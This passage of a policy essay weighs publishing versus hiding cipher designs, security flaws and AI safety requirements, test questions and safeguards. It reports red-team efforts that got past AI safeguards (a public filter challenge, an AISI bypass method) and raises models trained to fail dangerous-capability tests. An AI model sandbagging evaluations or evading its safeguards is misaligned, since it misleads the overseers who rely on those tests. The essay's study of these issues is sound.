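| Claimed key length | 64 bits | 64 bits | 80 bits |
| Effective key length | 54 bits in many networks | 40 bits | 32 bits |
| How outsiders got the full design | Taken from a phone, 1999 | From an anonymous source | Taken from a radio |
| Practical attack made public | 1999 | 2021 | 2023 |

Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. TEA1's keys lost 48 bits, so searching them was about 280 trillion times easier than users had reason to believe.

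A5/1 stayed secret for the shortest time. Parts of the design leaked in 1994, and Marc Briceno worked out the rest from a phone in 1999. Within months, Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner had described an attack that could find a key in about a second from two minutes of conversation, after a long one-off computation. In 2009, Karsten Nohl led a project that published the tables needed for a cheap attack. The phone companies' association replied that eavesdropping was still a long way from practical, and many networks kept using A5/1 for years.

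In 2021, Christof Beierle and colleagues found that two of the three internal registers in the GEA-1 cipher could start in only 2⁴⁰ joint states, instead of the 2⁶⁴ that their size allowed. They generated a million random designs of the same type, and none was nearly as weak, so they concluded that the weakness was deliberate. ETSI confirmed that export rules had limited the cipher's strength. It had barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the researchers still found the cipher in much newer models, including the iPhone XR.

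The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the secret TETRA cipher TEA1 from a radio and published its findings in July 2023. One step of the cipher reduced the 80-bit key to 32 bits, which a consumer computer could search in minutes. Customers had relied on TEA1 for more than 25 years. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said export controls had determined the cipher's strength. By then it had designed replacement ciphers, which it also planned at first to keep secret. In November 2023, after criticism from researchers, it agreed to publish all the TETRA ciphers, old and new.

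Even after that, some of the technology built on top of TETRA remained secret. In 2025 Midnight Blue examined an extra layer of encryption that some police and military users had bought for more protection. One version nominally used AES with a 128-bit key but reduced the key to 56 bits. AES itself was public and sound. The weakness was in the secret part of the product, which customers could not inspect.

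### Published but not read

In all the open cases so far, people tried hard to find flaws. Two failures in widely used internet security show what can happen when they don't.

WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks since 2004. When a device joins, it and the access point exchange four messages to set up a fresh key. If the access point does not receive the last message, it sends the third again. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that blocks the last message. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter that should make every encrypted packet different, which can let an attacker read the traffic. The flaw was in the standard itself, so nearly every correct implementation had it.

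Limited access may explain part of the 13-year delay, but a determined reader could get the Wi-Fi standards, and a Stanford team did. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes the standards, wrote them in meetings that few academics attended and charged for each text during its first six months. Green complained in 2017 that the texts were hard for ordinary researchers to find even after that. In 2005 the Stanford team published a proof that the four-message exchange was secure. The proof was correct about the secrecy of the key but did not cover what happens when a device installs a key twice. Vanhoef noticed the problem in open-source code while checking a detail for another paper, and wondered what would happen if the program called one function a second time.

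Paywalls probably reduced the number of readers, but we cannot tell from KRACK by how much. KRACK is better evidence that reviewers can approve a standard after checking the wrong property.

Anyone can read the source code of OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to run TLS. In 2012 its developers released a version with the flaw now known as Heartbleed. The flaw was in a new feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other repeats the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords and private keys.

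The published specification told programmers to discard any message with a false length, but OpenSSL's code did not do so. One developer wrote the code and another approved it. The flaw then remained in the public code for two years, until engineers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. About 17% of secure web servers were vulnerable when the news broke in April 2014. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, large technology companies that could have funded this work earlier pledged several million dollars to a fund for OpenSSL and similar projects.

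### Is secrecy to blame?

Comparing the 33 known breaks among NIST's submissions with the three in the secret ciphers above would make openness look worse than it is. Researchers attacked the public schemes because they could read them, and most of those schemes never protected anyone's data. The number of people relying on a flawed design when somebody exposes it matters more. Practically nobody was relying on HAWK or Rainbow, whereas A5/1 carried the calls of hundreds of millions of people.

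The sample of secret ciphers is also biased, because we usually hear about one only after someone has extracted and broken it. Skipjack is an exception. The NSA designed it in secret and declassified it in 1998. Cryptographers soon attacked a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, which left a thin security margin, but they found no practical attack on the full cipher. An organisation with enough good cryptographers can evidently design a decent cipher in secret, but few standards bodies have that many.

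Deliberate weakening is a more serious problem for the comparison, because ciphers weakened on purpose don't show whether publication catches accidental flaws. GEA-1 and TEA1 were weakened on purpose, by designers who knew that export rules required weak ciphers. A5/1 may have been too, since people involved in its design told the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* in 2014 that British officials had pressed for a shorter key.

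TETRA allows a nearly controlled comparison. The same organisation produced TEA1 and TEA2 for the same radio system in the same period and kept both secret, but it intended TEA2 for European public safety services and TEA1 for wider sale. Midnight Blue found no comparable shortcut in TEA2, so deliberate weakening explains TEA1's short key better than secrecy does. But deliberate weakening does not seem to explain the flaw in GEA-2, the successor to GEA-1. Beierle and colleagues saw no sign of it, yet they found an attack that needed far less work than a 64-bit key should require.

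Secrecy also hid the weakness from the people who depended on the cipher. DES, an older American cipher, also had too short a key, at 56 bits, and critics suspected that the NSA wanted it that way. But the key length was public, so Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman could object before DES became a standard in 1977, and worried banks could apply the cipher three times with different keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The public warnings did not get DES replaced quickly, but buyers could at least decide how much to trust it. TEA1's buyers could not, because the key length they were given was 80 bits.

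Publication does not always deter deliberate weakening either, as Dual_EC_DRBG showed. But outsiders publicly described the possible backdoor within 14 months of the standard's publication, while TEA1's customers waited more than 25 years to learn of its weakness.

### Who does the reading

Rainbow's history shows how much outside scrutiny depends on motive. Researchers attacked it in the early 2000s, then largely lost interest after 2008. Beullens credits the NIST competition with reviving the work. Rainbow's specification had been public throughout, but during the competition a break could keep it from becoming a world standard and make a researcher's career.

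Money also helps, though less predictably. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could solve a reduced version of SIKE. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that Castryck and Decru's code did so in under five minutes. The prize probably did not produce the attack, which came from specialists pursuing an idea in pure mathematics. Midnight Blue's work on TETRA was slower and less glamorous, and a grant from the Dutch foundation NLnet helped pay for it.

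NIST still depends heavily on volunteers. In December 2025 it asked them to keep attacking the signature candidates and to look for errors in the specifications and proofs (Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Green points out that the HAWK attack extended tools specialists already knew and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The flaw therefore probably survived two years of review because too few people had spent long enough studying HAWK.

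AI makes this kind of attention much easier to buy. A standards body could spend $100,000 on each of HAWK's eight remaining rivals, a total of $800,000. Checking the results may cost more. Anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is too large to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in a method that Claude had found in a week. Green expects checking to become the bottleneck, because models are good at producing correct results but even better at producing ones that look correct.

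### From ciphers to AI requirements

Some parts of an AI standard are enough like a cipher that outside scrutiny can test them in the same way. The simplest are rules for protecting model weights from theft, since they are ordinary computer security. Safeguards against misuse are another good candidate. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a set of filters and make a model answer eight questions about chemical weapons, a test specific enough that everyone could agree on whether the filters had failed. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and the filters did fail. Four people got answers to all eight questions, and one of them used a single method throughout.

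Outsiders can also find counterexamples to a numerical rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, though the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, by its own tests, was comparable to leading closed models of the time. It reported that the model used 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Outsiders could do this calculation and see that the threshold was a poor stand-in for capability, but they would have found a secret threshold much harder to challenge.

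Most requirements for frontier AI are less precise than those for cryptography. Suppose a standard requires developers to reduce a risk to an "acceptable" level, and a critic objects that one developer has accepted too much risk. The critic can't settle the matter by running code. The developer can reply that the critic misjudges the likelihood of an attack, undervalues the model's benefits or has misread the clause. SIKE's inventor conceded in 14 minutes because both sides already agreed on what counted as a break, whereas a committee drafting an AI standard has to create that agreement first.

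Even a precise claim may cover the wrong thing. The Stanford proof was right about Wi-Fi keys but did not cover how devices used them. An evaluator could show that a model refuses dangerous questions in a chat window and overlook what it does when it can run programs for hours. Public review helps with this problem only if the published standard includes its assumptions as well as its conclusions. Drucker and Gueron found the flaw in the TLS 1.3 proofs because they could read what earlier researchers had assumed about clients and servers.

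Timing is perhaps the biggest obstacle. Researchers took 11 years to break the protocol behind SIKE and 17 to break Rainbow. They were in time because governments adopt new ciphers slowly and can keep using the old ones while they wait. A frontier model may be used by hundreds of millions of people within weeks of its release, and its successor may appear within months. If a quarter of the mathematical schemes that survived 13 months of expert attack still had serious flaws, it would be rash to expect a three-month public enquiry to find most of the flaws in the European AI standards. AI reviewers could speed up the search, but they could also give a small committee more plausible objections than it could check.

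The TLS working group's approach would be worth copying for the narrower, testable parts of a standard. A drafting committee could publish the exact claim, pay several independent teams to attack it, and delay approval until it had answered their findings. The European bodies' accelerated procedure for AI standards, by contrast, allows a committee to leave comments for the next version.

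## What to publish and what to keep secret

When a committee publishes a draft standard so that outsiders can find its flaws, attackers can read it too. Cipher designers can mostly ignore this risk because, under Kerckhoffs's principle, the only secret is a key that users can replace. A requirement for frontier AI involves more kinds of information, including test questions, safety filter settings and data centre layouts, which range from useless to very useful for an attacker.

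### When openness makes no difference

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that in an ideal world a system is equally secure whether or not outsiders can inspect it. He gave a fuller account in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

Suppose a large program contains many bugs, and each random test has a small probability *Eᵢ* of triggering bug *i*. Engineers fix every bug as soon as a test triggers it. After *t* tests, the chance that bug *i* is still there is about e^(−*Eᵢt*), so it adds *Eᵢ*e^(−*Eᵢt*) to the chance that the next test fails. Common bugs disappear quickly, but there are many rarer ones behind them. In well-tested software, the number of bugs with a trigger probability near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Adding up their contributions gives

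∫ ε · (*K*/ε) · e^(−ε*t*) dε ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the amount of testing therefore halves the failure rate. An attacker looking for a security hole is also running tests, so *K*/*t* is the attacker's chance of success on each try.

If the company hides its source code, every bug becomes λ times harder to find. The defenders' *t* tests are then only as effective as *t*/λ tests with the source code, so more bugs survive, and an attacker who had the code would succeed with probability λ*K*/*t*. But the attacker does not have the code either, which divides the probability by λ and brings it back to *K*/*t*.

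Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. The table uses λ = 4, *K* = 10 and 10,000 hours of testing, at one test an hour.

| Who can read the source code | Defenders' effective testing | Attacker's chance per hour | Average time to find a hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 hours | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |
| Nobody who tests or attacks | 2,500 hours | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |
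| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | 0.025% | 4,000 hours |

Companies that keep their code secret hope to gain an advantage by letting only defenders read it. Anderson thought this advantage would usually fade, because tens of thousands of outside users without the code soon do more testing than a few dozen employees with it. Secrecy can also reduce the amount of testing defenders do, because nobody else may help them. If the defenders who can read the code manage only 2,500 hours of testing, the attacker again needs 1,000 hours. Secrecy helps only if it slows attackers by a larger factor than it reduces defenders' testing.

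### What breaks the tie

The theorem assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random and that somebody fixes them immediately. Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions, and he used the theorem to work out which departures from them matter.

Several factors favour secrecy. Fixes take time, and attackers can use a published flaw in the meantime. For example, IBM once fixed a bug in its mainframe operating systems only around the eighth time customers reported it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. Defenders also have to protect every component, including any neglected one that attackers choose to concentrate on.

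Rare bugs make this worse. If a system has a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, so there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the attacker's bug is among them. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that disclosing and fixing such bugs could do net harm, because it makes patched systems hardly any safer and unpatched ones trivial to attack.

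Other departures favour openness. Programmers may write better code when they expect strangers to read it. Hostile testers find more flaws than paid evaluators do, and a closed system attracts fewer hostile testers before it goes on sale. Vendors also put off fixing flaws that nobody else knows about. Anderson's team gave one company nine months' notice before publishing an attack, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. The processors that protect bank customers' PINs had been obscure for about 20 years when researchers published the first attacks on them in late 2000. Many more attacks followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

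The model fits AI requirements badly. A safety standard may have only five serious flaws, which is too few for their effects to average out, and a committee may take years to correct one. The theorem is still useful because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to publish a test or keep it secret. They should be able to name the asymmetry that makes their choice safer.

### Hidden pits and repeated attacks

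The American legal scholar Peter Swire proposed finding that asymmetry by rating any disclosure on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. His 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, tried to explain why programmers believe that secrecy doesn't provide security while soldiers believe that it does.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
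|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

Information sharing is the hard case. Both sides would learn something valuable, so the owner tries to tell selected defenders and nobody else.

Hiding a defence works better the closer each attack is to being the first. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), an early draft of the theory, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first intruder but is useless once the intruder's friends know where it is. Secrecy helps less when there are more attacks, when attackers learn more from each one, and when they tell one another what they learned. Defenders can regain some surprise by digging new pits at random. Secrecy works poorly for firewalls, encryption and mass-market software because attackers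 can easily probe them and share what they find. It works well for a hidden camera because intruders can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, liked the model but thought it was harder to estimate how much attackers learn than Swire allowed. A defender who underestimates this will wrongly assume that a secret is safe for weeks. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make. On a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) had objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary, so no attack on software is really the first. Swire replied that this is not true of software on someone else's computer, to which the attacker may not have continuous access.

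Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attack its safeguards in private as many times as they like. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send each attempt to the developer, who can notice it and change the filter. Keeping the filter secret can therefore help protect a hosted model, though probably for less time than its designers expect.

### Harms that nobody can patch

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both OpenAI and its critics defended their positions with ideas from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) posed the strongest challenge to applying those ideas to AI research.

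Publishing a software flaw is often helpful because a vendor can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge helps defenders even less, because it would not help anyone protect themselves against a nuclear weapon.

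Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the locks, because it exploits the way people deal with each other. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for judging whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. Publication makes the most difference to those who are skilled enough to use an idea but could not have discovered it. Defenders benefit according to whether a remedy exists, how many people will work on it and how much it costs to spread. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI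 research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. It leaves out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and holding laboratories accountable.

Supporters of openness replied, among other things, that attackers could build the same thing themselves, and two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to make the point. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that repeating a published result is much easier than having the idea, and that anyone setting a disclosure rule should consider what would happen if the whole field followed it.

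Another reply was that defenders need the model to build detectors. Grover, a model designed to write fake news, was published partly for this reason. But its developers also found that an attacker could run articles through the detector and keep only those that passed, and that these were harder to catch afterwards.

A third reply is that secrets may not last. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, advising virologists on whether to publish dangerous results, warned that security based on secrecy is inherently fragile. In addition, when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This shows that OpenAI was too worried about one weak model, but it is little evidence about models that can help with biology or hacking.

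Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research that makes AI more capable. A safety requirement usually contains much less that an attacker could use, and most of that is in a few identifiable parts.

### Seven layers of a requirement

It is therefore better to decide about each part separately than to argue over whether "the standard" should be public.

| Layer | Who gains from publication | Who gains from secrecy | Reasonable default |
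|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Courts, the public, small developers | Officials and developers who want discretion | Publish |
| Risk threshold | Critics who think it too lax or too strict | Developers who could not defend it in public | Publish |
| Test method | Evaluators who want to repeat or criticise it | Developers who benefit from a weak test | Publish, without hazardous detail |
| Test questions | Auditors looking for bad questions, developers who want to cheat, some attackers | Everyone who relies on the score | Withhold, but let independent auditors see them |
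| Results | Customers, the public, attackers choosing a model | Developers with poor results, possible victims | Publish the verdict and margin, withhold a detailed breakdown |
| Safeguard details | Researchers, other developers, attackers | Developers and the people whom the safeguard protects | Publish the design and failure rate, withhold settings and unfixed weaknesses |
| Site security | Other security teams, thieves | The developer and the public | Publish the required level and whether the site meets it, withhold the layout and gaps |

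Publishing duties and thresholds helps hardly any attackers. A developer might tune its model to fall just under a published threshold, but it could do the same with a secret one that regulators had shared with it. If a model just under the threshold is dangerous, the threshold is too high.

People can also cite security to justify secrecy when they have another motive. Swire later treated hiding information from attackers separately from hiding it from competitors, as Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes. A developer that refuses to publish a test score should have to say which attacker the score would help. One could ask the government the same question about the White House framework for reviewing frontier models, which it withheld in full even though the framework presumably contains duties and procedures as well as sensitive details.

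### A requirement on biological misuse

In the earlier example, a model must not give novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. The committee can publish this rule without revealing anything about biology.

It then has to define "substantial". It might recruit novices, let half of them use the model with its safeguards off and the other half use only the internet, and give everyone the same harmless laboratory task in place of a dangerous one. It could require that the model raise the success rate by no more than ten percentage points. Specialists may think this threshold is too high or the task too easy, but they can say so only if they can read the threshold and the method.

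Suppose a developer tests 100 novices in each group, and 20% of those with only the internet succeed, compared with 26% of those with the model. The difference is six points, so the model seems to pass if the limit is ten. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +18 points, and the true effect could easily be above ten. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 2 to just under 10, which would be good evidence that the effect is below the limit. An outsider could spot this problem from the published method and results without seeing the test questions.

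The questions and tasks should be kept secret. Good ones would focus on the steps where novices usually fail, so publishing them would show attackers what they most need to learn. Defenders would gain comparatively little, because knowing where attackers struggle does little to help develop a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe's centrifuge example is similar. A few independent biologists should still check the questions, since a badly chosen task could make a dangerous model look safe.

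The developer should publish the overall effect and its margin of error, but not a breakdown by topic. Attackers could use a breakdown to choose a model for each step, and it would be especially useful to them if they could download the weights.

How much a developer can keep secret about its safeguards depends on how people get the model. For a hosted model, the developer could say that it filters certain requests, publish how often independent testers got past the filter, and hold back the exact settings and any bypass it has not yet fixed. An open-weight developer can rely much less on secrecy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that people with the weights can get round built-in safeguards by training the model further. The standard should therefore assume that attackers know everything about those safeguards and can alter them. A model that passes only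 because its filter is secret should not pass as an open-weight model.

### Why public test questions wear out

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, shows what happens when everyone can read a test's questions. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 problems selected from an earlier set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. A model had to fix each bug without seeing the tests that would check its work. Developers widely reported their scores, and OpenAI used such results to track how capable models were becoming.

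OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. The company had used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or the problem descriptions from memory. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description never mentioned, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

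This can happen without anyone cheating. The problems and their solutions were on the public internet, and developers train their models on much of it. A higher score may then mean only that a model has seen more of the answers.

OpenAI found a second fault with the opposite effect. Engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and judged that 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious defects. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for instance because a function had a different name from the one the test expected. If those 82 problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most 84% on the whole benchmark. The best reported score was 80.9%.

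So publication ruined the questions as a measure, but it also let anyone check them. Experts had reviewed each problem three times before the benchmark's release and missed these defects. If the questions had been secret, outsiders could not have found the defects.

In a safety test, contamination can also make a model look less capable than it is. A developer that knows the exact questions about dangerous biology could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving related knowledge intact, which would lower the score without removing the danger.

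### Held-out tests and whom they ask us to trust

A held-out test has a public method, but its questions are hidden from developers. It can reveal contamination. Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 public questions correctly but only 70% of 200 hidden ones of equal difficulty. The gap is about five times its standard error, which would almost never happen by chance, so the model has probably seen the public questions or very similar ones.

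When test questions are secret, everyone else has to trust whoever keeps them to write good ones, grade the answers fairly and show the questions to nobody. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, showed how easily that trust can be damaged. OpenAI announced an impressive score on it in December 2024. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that it was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to trust that it hadn't.

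Running the test can also reveal the questions. If the model is on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question. The evaluator can ask the developer not to keep records, but this is hard to verify. The evaluator can also run the model on its own computers, but that creates another place from which thieves could steal the weights. Replacing the questions often is more dependable and follows Swire's advice to keep digging new pits, but it is expensive because experts have to write each batch.

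With little effort, the keeper can reduce the trust required by publishing a cryptographic hash of the question file before a test. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. After retiring the questions, the keeper can publish them so that anyone can confirm they match the hash and look for mistakes. It would have to give retired questions about biological weapons to a panel of independent specialists instead. These checks would catch a keeper that swapped questions after seeing the results, but not one that had leaked them beforehand, so the keeper should take no money from the developers it tests, or at least disclose any it takes.

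### Public requirements, private defences

Computer security already has a good example of separating these layers for frontier AI. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a report on protecting model weights from theft, intended to give developers and policymakers a common language for how well a company is protected. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL1 can keep out amateurs. One at SL3 should withstand organised criminals and malicious employees, and SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

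Defenders learn more from a published list of 38 methods of theft than their most dangerous opponents do. A foreign intelligence service probably knows most of the methods already, but a fast-growing AI company may not.

Others have since turned the top level into a specification. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which first appeared in March, contains 43 controls and is meant to protect against attacks by states by 2028 or 2029. It adapts NIST's public catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan for them years ahead. NIST is also preparing adaptations of the catalogue for AI, including one for AI developers.

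A thief who reads that a site needs isolated rooms and vetted staff still does not know which room holds the model weights or which employee has debts. But a chip supplier who reads the requirements can start designing products that meet them. Publishing the requirements is particularly valuable because so many companies have to prepare.

In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker noted that the laboratories do not publicly state which level they have reached, and guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. If that is right, the public can read what protection against a hostile state would require but cannot find out how far each company is from providing it. Publishing an exact list of gaps would help thieves. An independent assessor could instead give that list to the government and publish only whether the company met the level it had promised,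 perhaps after allowing a few months for repairs. Publishing a failure would still show thieves which company to target first, but capable states can probably work this out for themselves, while customers and legislators can't.

Strong secrecy can also make safety harder to check. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels from model weights to the ideas behind them, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It finds that the central defence is to divide information so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels, this could mean isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and companies might need the government's help. The report describes what each level would require but doesn't recommend adopting any of them. Adopting the highest levels would hinder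 spies, but also outside evaluators and employees trying to find out whether another team was breaking a safety rule. A standard at those levels should therefore specify who is allowed in to check.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that people had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

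Repairs are uneven across software projects. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Smaller projects have fewer people to do this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reported VulnCheck's critical analysis of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% had a recorded fix, though some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the ledger.

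In Anderson's model, AI increases testing on both sides, which alone would not favour either. It also makes hidden code easier to analyse, which pushes λ towards 1 and leaves less to gain from hiding it. But the model assumes somebody fixes each bug immediately, and that assumption is now failing on a large scale. If AI finds 100 flaws a week in a program and its maintainers can fix 40, the backlog grows by 60 a week, and attackers with similar AI can find many of the same flaws.

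Rescorla's worry depended on software having too many flaws to find them all. AI might eventually prove him wrong by finding nearly all the serious flaws in an important program, which would give defenders a lasting advantage. The 2026 figures show no sign of this yet, but they cover all software, so progress in a few well-maintained programs might not show up in them.

For now, the case for publishing requirements is as strong as before because attackers gain so little from them, but the case for immediately publishing the details of an unfixed flaw has weakened. A security standard for AI developers could require them to report flaws privately to whoever can fix them, and to publish the details once a fix is available or a set deadline has passed. The deadline is necessary because vendors delay, as Anderson found. It should also be short, because if one company's model found a flaw this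 week, another's may be able to find it next month.

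## Whether compliance can be tested

Once a requirement is public, any developer can claim to meet it. Checking the claim takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can lead to an unsafe system being certified.

### From requirement to certificate

Suppose a standard requires that a hosted model not help people carry out cyberattacks, even when they try to get round its safeguards. An assessor cannot test that requirement as written, because an attacker with unlimited time could probably get something harmful out of any model. The standards body first has to turn it into a criterion that two assessors would apply the same way. For instance, the criterion could be that four experts with 200 hours and $20,000 of computing must not get usable answers to more than five out of 100 malicious requests.

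The assessor then picks the requests, decides what counts as usable and runs the test. The evidence is a record of what the experts tried, how the model replied and exactly which system they attacked. If the assessor is satisfied, a certification body can issue a certificate. It should give the model version, the active safeguards, the criterion and the date, none of which a buyer can learn from a logo on a website.

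Whether a system passes can depend on how the test is designed. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a single method of defeating GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They also built software that applied the method automatically throughout long tasks. Testers who only typed in requests one at a time might have judged the same safeguards adequate.

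### Procedures and performance

A management standard leads to a different audit. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and information for users, and the company has to justify leaving any out. In the cyberattack example, the auditor would ask whether the company had a procedure for testing safeguards, a person in charge of it and records showing that staff followed it. The auditor would not ask how many malicious requests the model still answered, because the standard sets no limit.

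A performance test has the opposite weakness. It can show that one version of a model met the limit in one month, but a careless company could pass it and then release something worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls a related mistake "portfolio blindness". An assessor may correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model, or a version with weaker safeguards for one customer. Testing the public product also reveals little about how well the company protects its model weights. Someone has to examine the organisation to find these problems.

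Some evidence suggests that management standards can change results as well as paperwork. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US industrial facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their air pollution more than uncertified ones. But regulators were already collecting pollution figures from these facilities, so managers could see whether a new procedure worked. Frontier developers have no equally good measure of the risk of catastrophe.

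### Standards and developers' own frameworks

In published safety frameworks, several developers describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model reaches them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000 (for any organisation), ISO/IEC 23894 (its AI counterpart) and ISO 14971 (for medical devices).

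| | Risk management standards | Developers' frameworks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to consider | A procedure for finding them | Mostly a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| When a risk is too high | Criteria based on likelihood and severity | Capability thresholds, mostly in words and seldom justified |
| How to analyse a risk | Several methods, usually unspecified | Mainly tests of the model, sometimes with triggers for deeper testing |
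| What to do about it | Choose and justify a remedy, then assess the remaining risk | Specific safeguards, or a decision not to release |
| Who is responsible | Top management, with separate oversight | Varies by company |
| Outside testing | Rarely mentioned | Included in some frameworks |

Neither the standards nor the frameworks give an assessor everything needed to judge compliance. The standards require a company to explain its criteria, but they were not written for frontier models and rarely name a suitable test. The frameworks name tests, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they often don't make clear how a score relates to the likelihood or severity of harm. They also don't make clear whether the same level in two areas, such as biology and automated AI research, means the same amount of risk.

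Aviation regulators use a much clearer criterion of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. An auditor can check that a frontier developer ran the tests its framework promised, but cannot use the framework to say how unlikely a catastrophe is.

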